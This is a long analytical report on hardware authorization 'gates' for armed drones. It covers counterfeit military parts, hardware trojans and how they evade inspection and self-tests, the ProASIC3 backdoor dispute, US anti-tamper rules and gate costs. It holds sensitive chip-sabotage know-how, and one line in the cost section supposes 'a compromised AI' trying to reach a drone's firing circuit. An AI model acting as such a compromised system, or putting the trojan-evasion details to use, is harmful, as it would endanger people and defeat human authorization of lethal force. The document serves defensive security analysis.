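The best-known figures on fake parts come from the US Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), which found about 1,800 cases in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million suspect parts. Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) lists mission computers for the THAAD missile among the affected equipment, and Air & Space Forces Magazine adds the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. Defense Daily reports that one Chinese company supplied roughly 84,000 of the parts.

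Investigators traced about 100 of the 1,800 cases, and more than 70% of those led to China, according to a hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2011). Most of the other traced cases led to known resale points for Chinese parts. Nextgov's statement that 70% of the parts came from China is broader than this evidence, which covers only the traced cases.

Stars and Stripes (2012) reported that the committee blamed the defense industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors. An order gate could face the same problem late in its life. If the gate stays in service for 30 years, the manufacturer will probably stop making its chip long before then, and the owner may have to buy spares from independent distributors.

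Buying from unknown dealers was risky. In GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), congressional auditors bought 16 supposedly military-grade parts through internet sales platforms, and none was legitimate. Some of the part numbers they requested did not exist, and vendors supplied parts for them anyway, so the result does not show that every part on those platforms was fake.

A defense law that President Obama signed on December 31, 2011 required the Pentagon to develop ways to trace and test parts. Congress has amended the rules every year since, according to ERAI, a company that tracks counterfeit electronics. A limited search found no later public count of similar scope, so it is unclear how well the rules have worked or how common counterfeits are in military supply today.

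### Triggers and effects

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It can make the chip, for example, approve an order, refuse one or leak a secret. It usually has a trigger, such as a date, a location or a particular message, and the chip works normally until the trigger occurs.

A gate is an attractive target because its output is a single yes or no. A trojan that makes the gate approve every order will pass any test that uses only valid orders. The owner can catch it by sending a forged order, unless the trojan activates only on a trigger. If the trigger is a secret 64-bit number, a test bench that tries a million numbers per second will need about 290,000 years on average to find it.

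A trojan that makes the gate accept invalid orders is most useful to someone who already has the weapon, such as a faction in the depot, or to an attacker who controls the flight software. An enemy with neither would gain more from a trojan that makes the gate reject valid orders. The gate has to examine messages from anyone with a transmitter, so the enemy could broadcast the trigger and disarm every drone in range. If the trigger were a date, the enemy would not need a transmitter.

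### Changes that a microscope cannot see

Engineers build most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. For example, an inverter flips its input, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. Most design companies send their finished layouts to an outside factory, called a foundry, where one employee with access to the files could swap a few cells.

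*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examined electron microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, where smaller numbers mean finer and newer circuits. It compared cells by their vias, the tiny metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. At 28 nanometers, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of dots. The 40- and 90-nanometer chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometer chip had only near matches. Most of the closest pairs were logical opposites, like the inverter and the buffer.

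The team then designed a small processor with a circuit that checks whether a program may use protected memory. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in the 65-nanometer version, made the circuit always grant access, and no wires had to move. An order gate's final decision is a similar check, so a comparably small change might defeat it.

Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture the altered processors, and their trojan had no trigger, so any program that did something forbidden would expose it. They say a version that stayed hidden until triggered would need significantly more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

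### How often inspection works

The images came from an earlier study, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), which compared the four chips with layouts that differed from them in some cells. It found every difference in the three older generations but missed some in the 28-nanometer chip. Electronics For You reports about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

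Dorschel and colleagues' newer method found all the changes in all four chips, although it raised more false alarms at 65 nanometers. But an attacker could have chosen changes that were harder to detect. In tests of the ten most similar pairs at 65 nanometers, the method missed at most about 20% of swaps for eight pairs and about half for the other two. For the five identical-looking pairs at 28 nanometers, it missed a very large share.

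The remedy is to design chips without the nine types of cell in those five pairs. When the team redesigned the 28-nanometer processor this way, its area, delay and power use each rose by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. This works only against swapped cells. A foundry could still alter the chemistry of individual transistors in ways that these images do not show.

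Inspection also destroys the chip, so the owner can examine only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could put a trojan in only part of a batch. Suppose 100 of 10,000 gates have one. If the owner destroys 20 gates, he has an 18% chance of picking at least one altered gate, and he would have to destroy nearly 300 for a 95% chance. But an attacker who alters only 100 gates controls only 1% of the fleet, which may be enough to start an unauthorized attack but not to disarm an army.

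Electrical tests do not destroy the chip, but they can miss even a trojan that has no rare trigger. Many chips test themselves by running a fixed set of inputs and compressing the results into one short value. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that an attacker can alter a circuit so that the self-test still produces the expected value.

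Designers can also try to leave no room for a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 chip designers tried to secure 7-nanometer layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimized layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

The most famous claim of a backdoor in a military chip concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA (a chip whose logic the customer sets after manufacture). Actel introduced it in 2005, and Microsemi later acquired Actel. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) describes undocumented functions protected by a secret key, which the researchers extracted through a side channel. *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* (Skorobogatov) states that anyone with the key could reprogram or disable the chip, even if the customer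 had locked it. Only a new chip design could remove the problem.

Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature" for getting around a customer's security. In eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company says the chip has an internal facility for factory testing, but that this is disabled in every chip it ships and that accessing it on a chip the customer has programmed requires the customer's passcode.

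Both sides therefore agree that the test facility exists, and Skorobogatov says Microsemi confirmed to him that this facility was what he had found. They disagree about whether the customer's passcode keeps others out, and the public statements do not settle that. Each side had a commercial interest, since Microsemi was selling the chip and Skorobogatov was seeking funding for his scanning technique.

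Skorobogatov attributes the backdoor to the manufacturer. Some early coverage said that China had planted it, but he denies ever claiming this. The case is not evidence of a trojan added by a foundry, but a legitimate test feature can be as dangerous as a trojan if its key leaks. If Skorobogatov is right and Drone 0417's gate ran on such a chip, a depot technician with the key could rewrite the gate to approve everything.

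### Royal Navy cameras and India's laboratories

In August 2026 it emerged that cameras on the Royal Navy's K3 Scout, an uncrewed boat for surveillance and strike missions, had been sending signals to an internet address in China. Business Standard's *UK Navy finds Chinese parts in unmanned vessels, officials deny data breach* (2026) says that a routine security check found these "heartbeat" signals, which show that a device is switched on and may include its location. Britain had bought 20 of the boats for about £12.3 million. The Ministry of Defence found no evidence that anyone had accessed or transmitted its data.

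The boats' maker, Kraken, had bought the cameras from another company, which had vouched for their security. TechRadar's *Royal Navy special forces drones caught quietly sending secret heartbeat signals* reports that the signals continued for several months and that Kraken later admitted its checks on the parts' origin had failed. The Navy removed the boats' internet connection and still uses them. *Royal Navy completes first shipboard launch and recovery of K3 USV* (Singsit, 2026) describes their first launch from a warship.

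Nobody has published evidence of a hidden circuit in the cameras. The signals could have come from their ordinary software, since many internet cameras contact their maker's servers. The case still shows that a supplier's assurances about a part's basic behavior can be wrong. The check succeeded because the cameras were transmitting, but it would have missed a trojan that was still waiting for its trigger.

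India has begun screening drones before using them. Outlook India's *Army Sets Up Six Cyber Labs To Detect Hidden Flaws* (2026) describes AASHVAST, a system that examines the software stored in a drone's chips for about 14 kinds of flaw. These include concealed commands, embedded passwords and keys, remote-access tools, and faults that appear only at a certain time or place. One laboratory has opened in Delhi, and the army plans at least five more.

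Such a laboratory could find a second verification key in a gate's memory or a date trigger in its program. It would probably miss a trojan in the circuits, which would leave the stored software unchanged. The published accounts give no detection rates.

The laboratories may have many parts to examine. Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026) reports that an industry group, the Drone Federation India, counted 689 government tenders since 2021 that specified Chinese drones or parts, 580 of them from army units. Khan (2026), in *Army Buying Chinese Drone Parts Despite Ban*, quotes a complaint that units ask for the parts by name. A ban gives little protection if buyers ignore it. However, the federation has an interest in keeping Chinese competitors out, and a Chinese part is not necessarily counterfeit or malicious.

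### Loading the verification key

A factory can load the wrong verification key. To check for this, the owner can send the gate a test order that the officials have signed and that permits no weapon function. If someone has replaced the officials' key with his own, the gate will reject the order.

An extra key is harder to detect, because a gate that holds both the officials' key and the attacker's will accept the test order and reject random forgeries. The owner has to read out the gate's entire key memory, using equipment that the factory does not control, and compare it with an approved copy. A chip with a trojan could still return false contents, as could a replacement gate.

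Chipmakers sell systems that reduce the risk from a dishonest assembly plant. A Microsemi press release on Design & Reuse describes one that manages keys securely, detects counterfeit chips, prevents the plant from making extra copies, and records which chips the plant programmed and with what. The owner still has to trust whoever runs the system, because a bad key is unsafe even if the system records it accurately.

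### Which defense stops whom

| Defense | Adversary it stops | Adversary it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approved dealers and routine tests | Most counterfeiters | A designer or foundry that adds a trojan |
| Trusted foundry | A hostile chip factory | A dishonest designer, or a single insider |
| Microscope inspection | Someone who swaps cells after the design is finished | A foundry that alters few chips or makes invisible changes |
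| Open design | A designer who hides a backdoor | A foundry that builds something else |
| Chip fingerprints | A dealer or technician who substitutes another chip | Anyone who altered the chip before its fingerprint was recorded |
| Gates from two suppliers | One dishonest supplier that wants a false yes | Two suppliers working together, or one that wants a false no |

A trusted foundry is a chip factory that the owner's government has vetted. Few such factories can make the most advanced chips, but a gate does little computing, so it could use an older process, which may also be easier to inspect. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticating the design files and logging every change, which makes it harder for one insider to swap cells unnoticed.

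An open design helps inspectors as well as reviewers. *Design for Assurance* (2023) notes that taking a chip apart is effective when the original layout is available for comparison. But an open design can also help attackers, as the published code of TROPIC01 did.

A chip's fingerprint comes from the same small manufacturing differences that let a tamper-sensing enclosure generate a key. The factory records how each chip responds to certain measurements, and the owner repeats the measurements on delivery. A clone will respond differently, even if it has the same design and label.

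Using two gates with separate switches makes laser attacks harder and also keeps a trojan in one gate from arming the weapon on its own. Suppose the gates come from two independent suppliers, each with a 2% chance of delivering gates with a trojan that can falsely approve an order and a 2% chance of delivering gates with one that can falsely reject an order. The chance that both gates can falsely approve an order is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But either gate can disarm the weapon alone, so the chance that a trojan can cause a false rejection nearly doubles, to about 4%.

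Three gates, any two of which can arm the weapon, reduce both risks to about 0.12%. The designer could give the firing energy three routes, each through the switches of a different pair of gates. The weapon would then not need a separate chip to count the votes, which would itself be a target for a trojan. But the three-gate design adds a third chip to every weapon, and the fuze safety board would have to examine three routes instead of one.

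These numbers depend on the suppliers being independent, but suppliers with different names may still use the same foundry, license the same cryptographic circuit from a third company or buy from the same dealer. To check, the owner has to trace each gate back through its designers and factories.

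## The US anti-tamper program

The Pentagon's anti-tamper program, which has run since 1999, is meant to slow down opponents who obtain a US weapon and take it apart to copy its technology or develop a countermeasure. An order gate needs similar protection, but the program's rules were written to protect secrets, and a gate needs protecting even if the key it stores is public.

Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, describe an imaginary drone that crashes in enemy territory with an undamaged air-to-air missile. The missile relies on special software to defeat jamming. If the enemy reads the software, it can update its jammers, making every missile of that type less useful. They also cite a real case, the AIM-9, a US air-to-air missile of the 1950s that the Soviet Union obtained and quickly copied.

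### Who runs the program

An under secretary of defense started the program with a memo in February 1999, and the Air Force took charge of it in 2001. The current rules are in Department of Defense Directive (DoDD) 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015). Under the directive, the Secretary of the Air Force issues technical guidance and checks that different programs protect similar technology consistently. Each service plans and tests the protection of its own weapons.

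The Pentagon's anti-tamper director told an industry conference that the directive was being updated (Woods 2022, *Critical Program Information Identification*). The update does not seem to have appeared. *DoW Directives*, the official list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), has entries from as late as June 2026 but still shows the 2015 directive, last changed in December 2020. That change only moved responsibility for the directive to a different office.

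### From a list of secrets to a test

A program office first looks for critical program information, which is hardware and software on the weapon, or on its training and maintenance equipment, that gives US forces a technical advantage. Documents about the weapon come under other rules. The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) tells engineers to break the system into its smallest parts and look for any that outperform what is on sale or in an adversary's arsenal. If Drone 0417 had unusually good software for spotting camouflaged vehicles, it would probably qualify, but an ordinary electric motor would not.

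The office then judges both the consequence of losing each item and the exposure of the weapon. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, defines consequence as the harm to US military advantage and the time and resources needed to regain that advantage. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will get the weapon through battlefield loss or export. Exposure would be high for Drone 0417, since some drones will come down in enemy territory.

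The office next chooses protection by weighing its cost against how long it will last. Huber and Scott consider a program that spends $50 million on development and could buy five years of protection for another $10 million. They doubt this is worth it, but think ten years for the same price would be more attractive in a larger program. They also see little point in heavily protecting a chip that commercial products will match in three to five years.

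The office records its choices in an anti-tamper plan, which also covers testing and the management of any keys. According to Woods, a first outline is due 105 days before Milestone A, when officials decide whether to start maturing the weapon's technology. People outside the program must later evaluate the finished protection. *Software Anti-Tamper*, from the defense purchasing reference site AcqNotes, adds that the program manager writes the validation plan and pays for tests on real or representative parts.

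Public documents do not describe these tests in any detail. Testers presumably have to attack a protection to find out how long it lasts, but the Pentagon classifies the techniques used on individual weapons and publishes no results. Huber and Scott attribute this secrecy to the fact that no technique is foolproof, and an attacker who knows which one he faces has a head start. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical protection would last a week or a decade.

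### Exported weapons

Exports get special attention because the buyer can keep a weapon for decades and study it, or let another country study it. Under the directive, the Air Force secretary and Pentagon policy officials must confirm that a weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements before it goes abroad. Some programs have planned to add protection only if the government approves an export.

The program also lets the government release some weapons for foreign sale that it would otherwise keep at home. This matters more as sales grow. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) cites about $118 billion in government-run foreign military sales in fiscal year 2024, up from just over $80 billion the year before.

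### What auditors found in 2004 and 2008

*Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, draws on information from 17 weapon programs and examines six of them closely. Program managers often disagreed with other officials about which technologies were critical. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another called his entire system one critical technology, and the agency picked out about 15 parts of it. In a third case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it at first, so an opponent could have learned about both systems from the unprotected one.

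One manager saw no need for anti-tamper protection because none of his program's critical technology was classified. The policy also covers unclassified technology, and his office estimated that it had already lost 30 systems in military operations.

Programs that started late had trouble adding anti-tamper protection. One applied a general-purpose coating that made the system malfunction. A national laboratory's attempted fix melted key components, and the contractor had to develop a different coating. Another program needed a technique that had been delayed from 2002 to 2006. Until it was available, US personnel were to keep the equipment in a locked room when it was abroad.

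Managers also had to find the money, usually without separate funding. GAO did not name the programs in these examples.

| Program | Estimated cost of anti-tamper | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a protected receiver | $31 million, adding 10% to unit cost | One service might not afford all the units it wanted |
| Program without enough money | $56 million, or 10% | Work waited for separate funding |
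| Program that rejected some of its contractor's proposals | $12.5 million instead of $35 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit later | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| System that might be exported | $87 million for two technologies, half of it for testing | Could take five years |

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up based on interviews with 14 program offices, found that the services still defined "critical program information" differently. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technology. The Navy used the term for software and called hardware "critical technologies". Some offices had received contradictory intelligence, typically about how well foreign countries could reverse engineer a weapon.

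Managers also had no good tool for comparing the strength or cost of different protections. The Missile Defense Agency had built a risk model, but the services and the Air Force office in charge of anti-tamper found it too long and complex. Four of five programs that had reached this stage struggled to decide how much protection was enough. One office assumed that following the National Security Agency's information security rules would be sufficient, although those rules do not guarantee protection against someone who takes the hardware apart.

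Both audits are old, and neither used a random sample of programs, so they do not show how common these problems are today. They also examined how the Pentagon managed anti-tamper, not how well the protections resisted attack.

### What later reviews found

GAO later closed both of its 2008 recommendations as implemented. By then the Pentagon had issued guidelines and created a two-day course, but it had not finished a manual on identifying and protecting critical program information. The 2015 directive turned the policy memos into formal rules for the whole department.

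The definitions were still in dispute in 2022, when Woods listed three definitions of critical program information in Pentagon rules and relayed an industry complaint that its identification was often not "accurate, consistent, or repeatable". He suggested a new term, "technology advantage elements", for the parts of a weapon that need protecting from reverse engineering. As of September 2026, the Department of War had not revised its main instruction on critical program information.

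The main changes in 2025 and 2026 concern the speed of exports. An April 2025 executive order directed the Pentagon to consolidate its approvals for releasing technology to foreign buyers. By May 2026, officials had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms and expected to finish the rest by November, according to GAO. The committee that reviews exports of stealth technology now also handles anti-tamper. GAO did not assess whether the anti-tamper protections work.

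Cheap drones may add to the pressure for lighter rules. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the current Congress, one speaker argued that requirements should fit the weapon, because a 3D-printed attack drone "is not an aircraft carrier". This argument is reasonable for protecting secret technology, since such a drone may contain little of it, but it is weaker for an order gate, because a drone with no secret technology can still kill people without authorization.

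### Secrets and decisions

Anti-tamper protects information for a limited time, mainly against foreign powers. For as long as the weapon works, an order gate must instead protect the requirement that enough officials approve a strike.

| | Anti-tamper | Order gate |
|---|---|---|
| Main opponents | Foreign powers with a captured or exported weapon | Foreign powers and the owner's own forces |
| What one successful attack yields | Knowledge that may weaken every weapon of that type | One usable weapon, and a method to repeat on others |
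| When protection can end | When the technology no longer gives an advantage | When the weapon can no longer be used |

The difference in opponents affects who may open the weapon. Anti-tamper has to let the owner's technicians make repairs, and Huber and Scott warn that self-destructing parts can make depot repairs difficult. An order gate may have to keep the same technicians out. The update Woods described would focus the directive on weapons that may be outside US control, so it would leave out a weapon in a US depot.

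Exports are the closest existing parallel. A foreign buyer lawfully holds the weapon, has trained technicians and manuals, and can work on it for years. Designers who protect a weapon from its buyer already have to treat the person holding it as a possible attacker. But they are trying to stop the buyer from learning how the weapon works while still letting him fire it.

The difference in duration could leave a gate unprotected halfway through its life. Suppose the designers of Drone 0417 put the gate under the same tamper-sensing cover as the target-recognition software, which protects the gate at little extra cost. Ten years later, commercial software is just as capable, so the program office removes the software's "critical" designation and orders replacement modules without the cover. This saving would be sensible if the cover protected only the software, but it also protected the gate,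 which still controls a bomb as dangerous as it was when new.

### Bringing a gate under these rules

The Pentagon would first have to designate the gate as worth protecting. The directive's definition of anti-tamper includes preventing the "alteration of a system due to reverse engineering", which describes a bypass well. But the protections apply only to critical program information, and the Department of Defense guidebook excludes cryptographic solutions from that category. It also excludes unmodified commercial technology, which could include the gate's chip. These exclusions make sense for protecting secrets, because an adversary who obtains a standard signature checker gains no military technology.

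A separate set of Pentagon rules protects mission-critical functions, mainly against sabotage through the supply chain. Under the definition Woods quotes, a function qualifies if its compromise would make the system less effective in its core mission. A compromise that made a gate refuse every order would clearly meet that test, but one that made it approve every order might not, because the weapon would still hit its targets. The Pentagon could cover the second case by adding a category for any part whose compromise would let a weapon act without a valid order.

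The test team would need more independence. Evaluators must already be independent of the program, but each service is responsible for evaluating its own weapons, and the Secretary of the Air Force is in charge of the whole system. A gate meant to restrain an Air Force unit should have testers who do not answer to the Air Force. Competing government agencies reportedly test permissive action links.

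Those testers would also have to measure how long a successful attack takes to repeat. When anti-tamper protects a secret, the time to the first successful attack matters most, because the attacker then has the information. Six months to find a bypass and two hours to repeat it might be a respectable result for anti-tamper, but not for a gate that has to restrain a faction with thousands of drones. The team should therefore start with the manuals, depot tools and spare gates that a faction would have, and repeat the tests as attack tools improve.

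The Pentagon would also have to decide who holds the anti-tamper documentation. The anti-tamper plan is an appendix to the weapon's general protection plan, so the program office that buys the weapon has a detailed account of how its protections work, and the manufacturer knows much of this too. This arrangement is acceptable when the opponent is a foreign power, but a faction that took over the program office would get the plan along with the weapons.

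An agency outside the service could keep the gate's detailed drawings and give depots only the instructions for replacing sealed modules. This would slow a faction down, but the manufacturer's engineers would still know the design, and the fuze safety boards would need to see any part that could affect arming. Over 30 years, some of those people will change jobs and some documents will leak, so the gate has to resist an attacker who has read its plans.

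## Paying for protection on cheap drones

GAO found that anti-tamper protection added about 10% to the unit cost of one weapon upgrade. Ten percent of a $500 drone is $50, which would have to cover the gate's chips and case, a technician's time and a share of the safety review.

### What drones cost in 2026

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles, often straight into the target. Travis Metz, who manages the Pentagon's Drone Dominance purchasing program, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Ukrainian FPV drones cost from $500 to the low thousands of dollars (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). He said Ukraine built about 4.5 million drones last year, nearly all of them small, and that he expected it to build about 6 million this year. One Ukrainian company makes 123,000 drones a month, according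 to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026).

The United States pays more per drone and buys far fewer. *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026) reports that it budgeted about $150 million for a first order of 30,000 attack drones, or about $5,000 each. The Pentagon had previously paid $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced plans in September to buy about 60,000 more.

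The target price per drone keeps changing. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* described the original plan to buy about 340,000 drones, with the price falling to $2,300. In March, Metz hoped for less than $2,000. By June, the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gave a target of about $3,000 and a total of more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

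Larger one-way attack drones can fly hundreds of kilometers. LUCAS costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000, according to Defense.info's *From Red Sea Defense to Epic Fury*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* puts the Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000, while the US Army secretary told Congress it costs $30,000 to $50,000, according to Defense Daily. US forces in the Middle East have received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones this year, along with over 100 uncrewed boats and submersibles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

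Boat prices vary widely with size. Britain's 20 K3 Scouts cost about £615,000 each, but uncrewed ships the size of a small corvette are expected to cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, costs roughly $30 million, according to *US plans to build new generation of low-cost combat drones* (Mishra, 2026). The Pentagon wants an attritable replacement, meaning one cheap enough that commanders accept losing some.

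### The parts of the bill

The figures in this table are rough estimates for large orders, not quoted prices. The cheap drone gets a basic gate with a simple tamper sensor, and the $35,000 drone gets better chips and a stronger enclosure.

| Cost per drone | Plausible range | $500 drone | $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | $1–5 | $2 | $5 |
| Separate processor, clock and board | $5–60 | $10 | $50 |
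| Tamper-responsive enclosure | $10–500 | $20 | $300 |
| Loading and checking keys | $5–50 | $10 | $50 |
| Weapons lost to false refusals | 0.1% of price | $0.50 | $35 |
| **Total if the drone already has a safe-and-arm device** | | **$42.50** | **$440** |
| Electronic safe-and-arm device | $50–2,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| **Total if it needs one** | | **$142.50** | **$1,440** |

*The Unusual Machines Approach to Low-Cost Drones and Drone Components* (2025) describes a US-approved flight controller, with a processor and motion sensors, that sells for $58, which suggests that the processor estimate is reasonable. The estimate for the safe-and-arm device is the least certain. Fowler's 1999 price range for missile safe-and-arm devices began at $500, but a device for a small drone can be simpler, and makers can spread its design cost over far more units.

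The owner also pays some costs once per design, however many drones it buys. The Drone Dominance Program values the safety review of a small drone's payload at about $500,000 per vendor, not counting the hardware that testers use up. If a security evaluation of the gate costs another $500,000, and key-loading equipment and training cost $1 million, the total is $2 million. These figures are estimates too, and they leave out the cost of the engineers who design the gate.

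| Drones built | One-time cost per drone | Full cost of gate, $500 drone | Full cost of gate, $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,042.50 (409% of price) | $2,440 (7%) |
| 10,000 | $200 | $242.50 (49%) | $640 (1.8%) |
| 60,000 | $33 | $76 (15%) | $473 (1.4%) |

These totals assume that the drone already has a safe-and-arm device. For a million $500 drones, the one-time cost falls to $2 per drone, and the gate adds about 9% to the price. For 200,000 American drones at $5,000 each, the gates would cost about $11 million, or 1% of the program's $1.1 billion budget.

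Even a small added cost can lose a manufacturer a sale. Livingstone (2026) reports in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* that makers of interceptor drones now compete over price differences of only thousands of dollars. A company that voluntarily adds a gate will look expensive next to one that doesn't, so the buyer has to require gates from every bidder.

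### Why the chip is the cheap part

At $2 each, secure elements for 200,000 drones would cost $400,000, less than one safety review. One review may not be enough, because each new pairing of payload and drone needs its own. The Pentagon chose 11 drone makers in its first competition and later picked five payload makers, according to Breaking Defense's *Five companies win DoD’s Drone Dominance small drone ‘Lethality Prize Challenge’*. If every maker's drone carried every maker's payload, there would be 55 pairings. At $500,000 each, the reviews would cost $27.5 million, or $458 per drone on an order of 60,000, which is 229 times the price of a secure element. The actual cost would probably be lower, since reviewers can reuse earlier results.

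A shared safe-and-arm device would avoid much of this repetition. *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (Barth, 2026) describes an Army device that recognizes which warhead a soldier has attached and adjusts its safety and firing settings. The device follows a common standard for small drones, so a gate built into it could serve many types of drone, but a flaw in that gate would affect all of them.

The Drone Dominance Program requires payloads to arm on command, but its published list of minimum functions does not include checking who sent it. Adding that requirement now would be cheaper than redesigning the payloads after the Pentagon has bought 200,000 of them.

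Reviews also take time. The program allows about 45 days, and one winning payload maker told Breaking Defense that its review would take eight weeks instead of months or years. At its current rate, the Ukrainian company would make about 185,000 drones in 45 days. A review that runs alongside other work may delay nothing, but if the factory had to wait for it, losing those drones would hurt the army far more than paying for the gates.

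Loading keys need not slow a factory much. If loading takes two minutes per drone, six stations can keep up with a line that finishes a drone every 23 seconds. A shortage of gates would be worse. If it cut output by 5%, the army would receive about 6,150 fewer drones a month.

Loading keys securely is harder near the front. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports on a $9 million contract to show that a company can build LUCAS drones at remote locations. Someone there would have to install the right verification key, give each drone an identity and start its counter. Whoever runs the factory could install a different key. The owner could load the gates in a guarded building and ship them sealed, but the factory would then have to stop work whenever a shipment went missing.

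### Is a $500 drone worth protecting?

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that small drones "should be cheap, rapidly replaceable, and categorized as consumable", the Arms Control Association reports. On this view, the owner should buy more drones instead of paying to protect them. Basic gates for 60,000 drones would cost about $4.6 million, including one-time costs, which is enough to buy 9,100 more drones at $500 each. An enemy who captures a drone gains little, and a faction could build its own from commercial parts. Metz expects the American drones to be used up within months, mostly in training, so they would not sit in depots for decades where someone could seize them.

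But a faction would care about how much damage it could do with the weapons it seized, and cheap drones do a lot of damage for their price. West and Metz say that small one-way attack drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine. The table shows how many of each platform $30 million buys.

| Platform | Price used | Number for $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drone | $500 | 60,000 |
| American FPV drone | $5,000 | 6,000 |
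| LUCAS | $35,000 | 857 |
| K3 Scout boat | About $800,000 | 37 |
| MQ-9 | $30 million | 1 |

A faction that stole an MQ-9 would also need a runway, a control station and a trained ground crew. FPV drones need far less support. At the Pentagon's first trial, experienced operators had only two hours of training on each new type. A faction could eventually build its own drones, but a coup may be over in a week, and armed drones seized from a depot would be ready on the first day.

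Armies leave rifles and artillery shells without gates, but the case for a gate is stronger for small drones because a faction can make many attacks with them while recruiting fewer people. Firing a thousand rifles at once takes a thousand soldiers, and some of them may refuse. One FPV pilot who launches every 20 minutes can make 30 attacks in ten hours. If software takes over the flying, one person may be able to launch hundreds of drones together, and the War Department wants the drones it fields by 2027 to use AI. The case for a gate therefore gets stronger as drones need fewer pilots, even if their price keeps falling.

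### Where to spend $10 million

An owner who can't afford strong protection everywhere has to choose where to put it. With made-up prices, $10 million could buy any one of these:

| Option | What the money buys | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic gate on every small drone | 200,000 gates at $50 | Drones that someone can work on by hand |
| Strong gates on launchers or control stations | 2,000 gates at $5,000 | Drones that accept another controller |
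| Strong gates on expensive platforms only | 100 gates at $100,000 | Every cheap drone |

A basic gate would stop a remote forger, a compromised AI that can't reach the firing circuit, and a soldier acting on impulse. It would not stop trained technicians for long, because cheap chips are vulnerable to inexpensive attacks. Still, a faction would have to recruit those technicians and keep them from talking.

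One control station with a gate can serve hundreds of drones, but each drone still needs a small gate of its own to check that its commands come from an approved station. Otherwise, the faction can use a different controller. If the station signs its commands, anyone who extracts its signing key can command every drone that trusts it.

Protecting only expensive platforms is the easiest option to justify in a budget. A $100,000 gate adds 0.3% to the price of an MQ-9, and such aircraft have room for two chips and a sealed enclosure. But this option protects the weapons a small faction would find hardest to operate and leaves unprotected the 200,000 it could use most easily.

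The right choice depends on the owner's situation. Ukraine is fighting for survival with $500 drones, and giving up 9% to 15% of them to pay for gates would be hard to justify. A country at peace that pays $5,000 per drone could fit basic gates for about 1% of the price. For LUCAS, even a fairly strong gate costs less than 2% of the price once the owner orders 10,000.

### Soldiers who remove the gate

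Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026) argues that the cheapest drone rarely gives the cheapest result. The same reasoning applies to gates. Suppose 30% of $500 drones hit their targets, so each hit costs $1,667. Now add a gate that costs $43 and wrongly refuses 5% of attacks in flight, perhaps because orders arrive late. Each hit then costs

$543 / (0.30 × 0.95) = $1,905,

which is 14% more. The soldier flying the drone doesn't pay for the gate, but he notices when one attack in 20 fails with enemy troops approaching. He has a good reason to take the gate out, and his commander may tell him to.

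If the gate wrongly refused only 0.1% of attacks, soldiers would hardly notice those refusals among the other failures. In the Pentagon's first trial, only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometers. In the second, all 11 types that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers, according to Harper. As drones become more reliable, soldiers will find it easier to blame the gate for the failures that remain.

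The gate can be easy to remove. The Drone Dominance Program prefers payloads that arrive fully assembled, but it also accepts "field packable" ones, which soldiers fill with explosive themselves. Soldiers who can assemble a payload may also be able to fit a simpler fuze without a gate. Once one unit works out how, the method will spread to others, and a faction can learn it from any of them.

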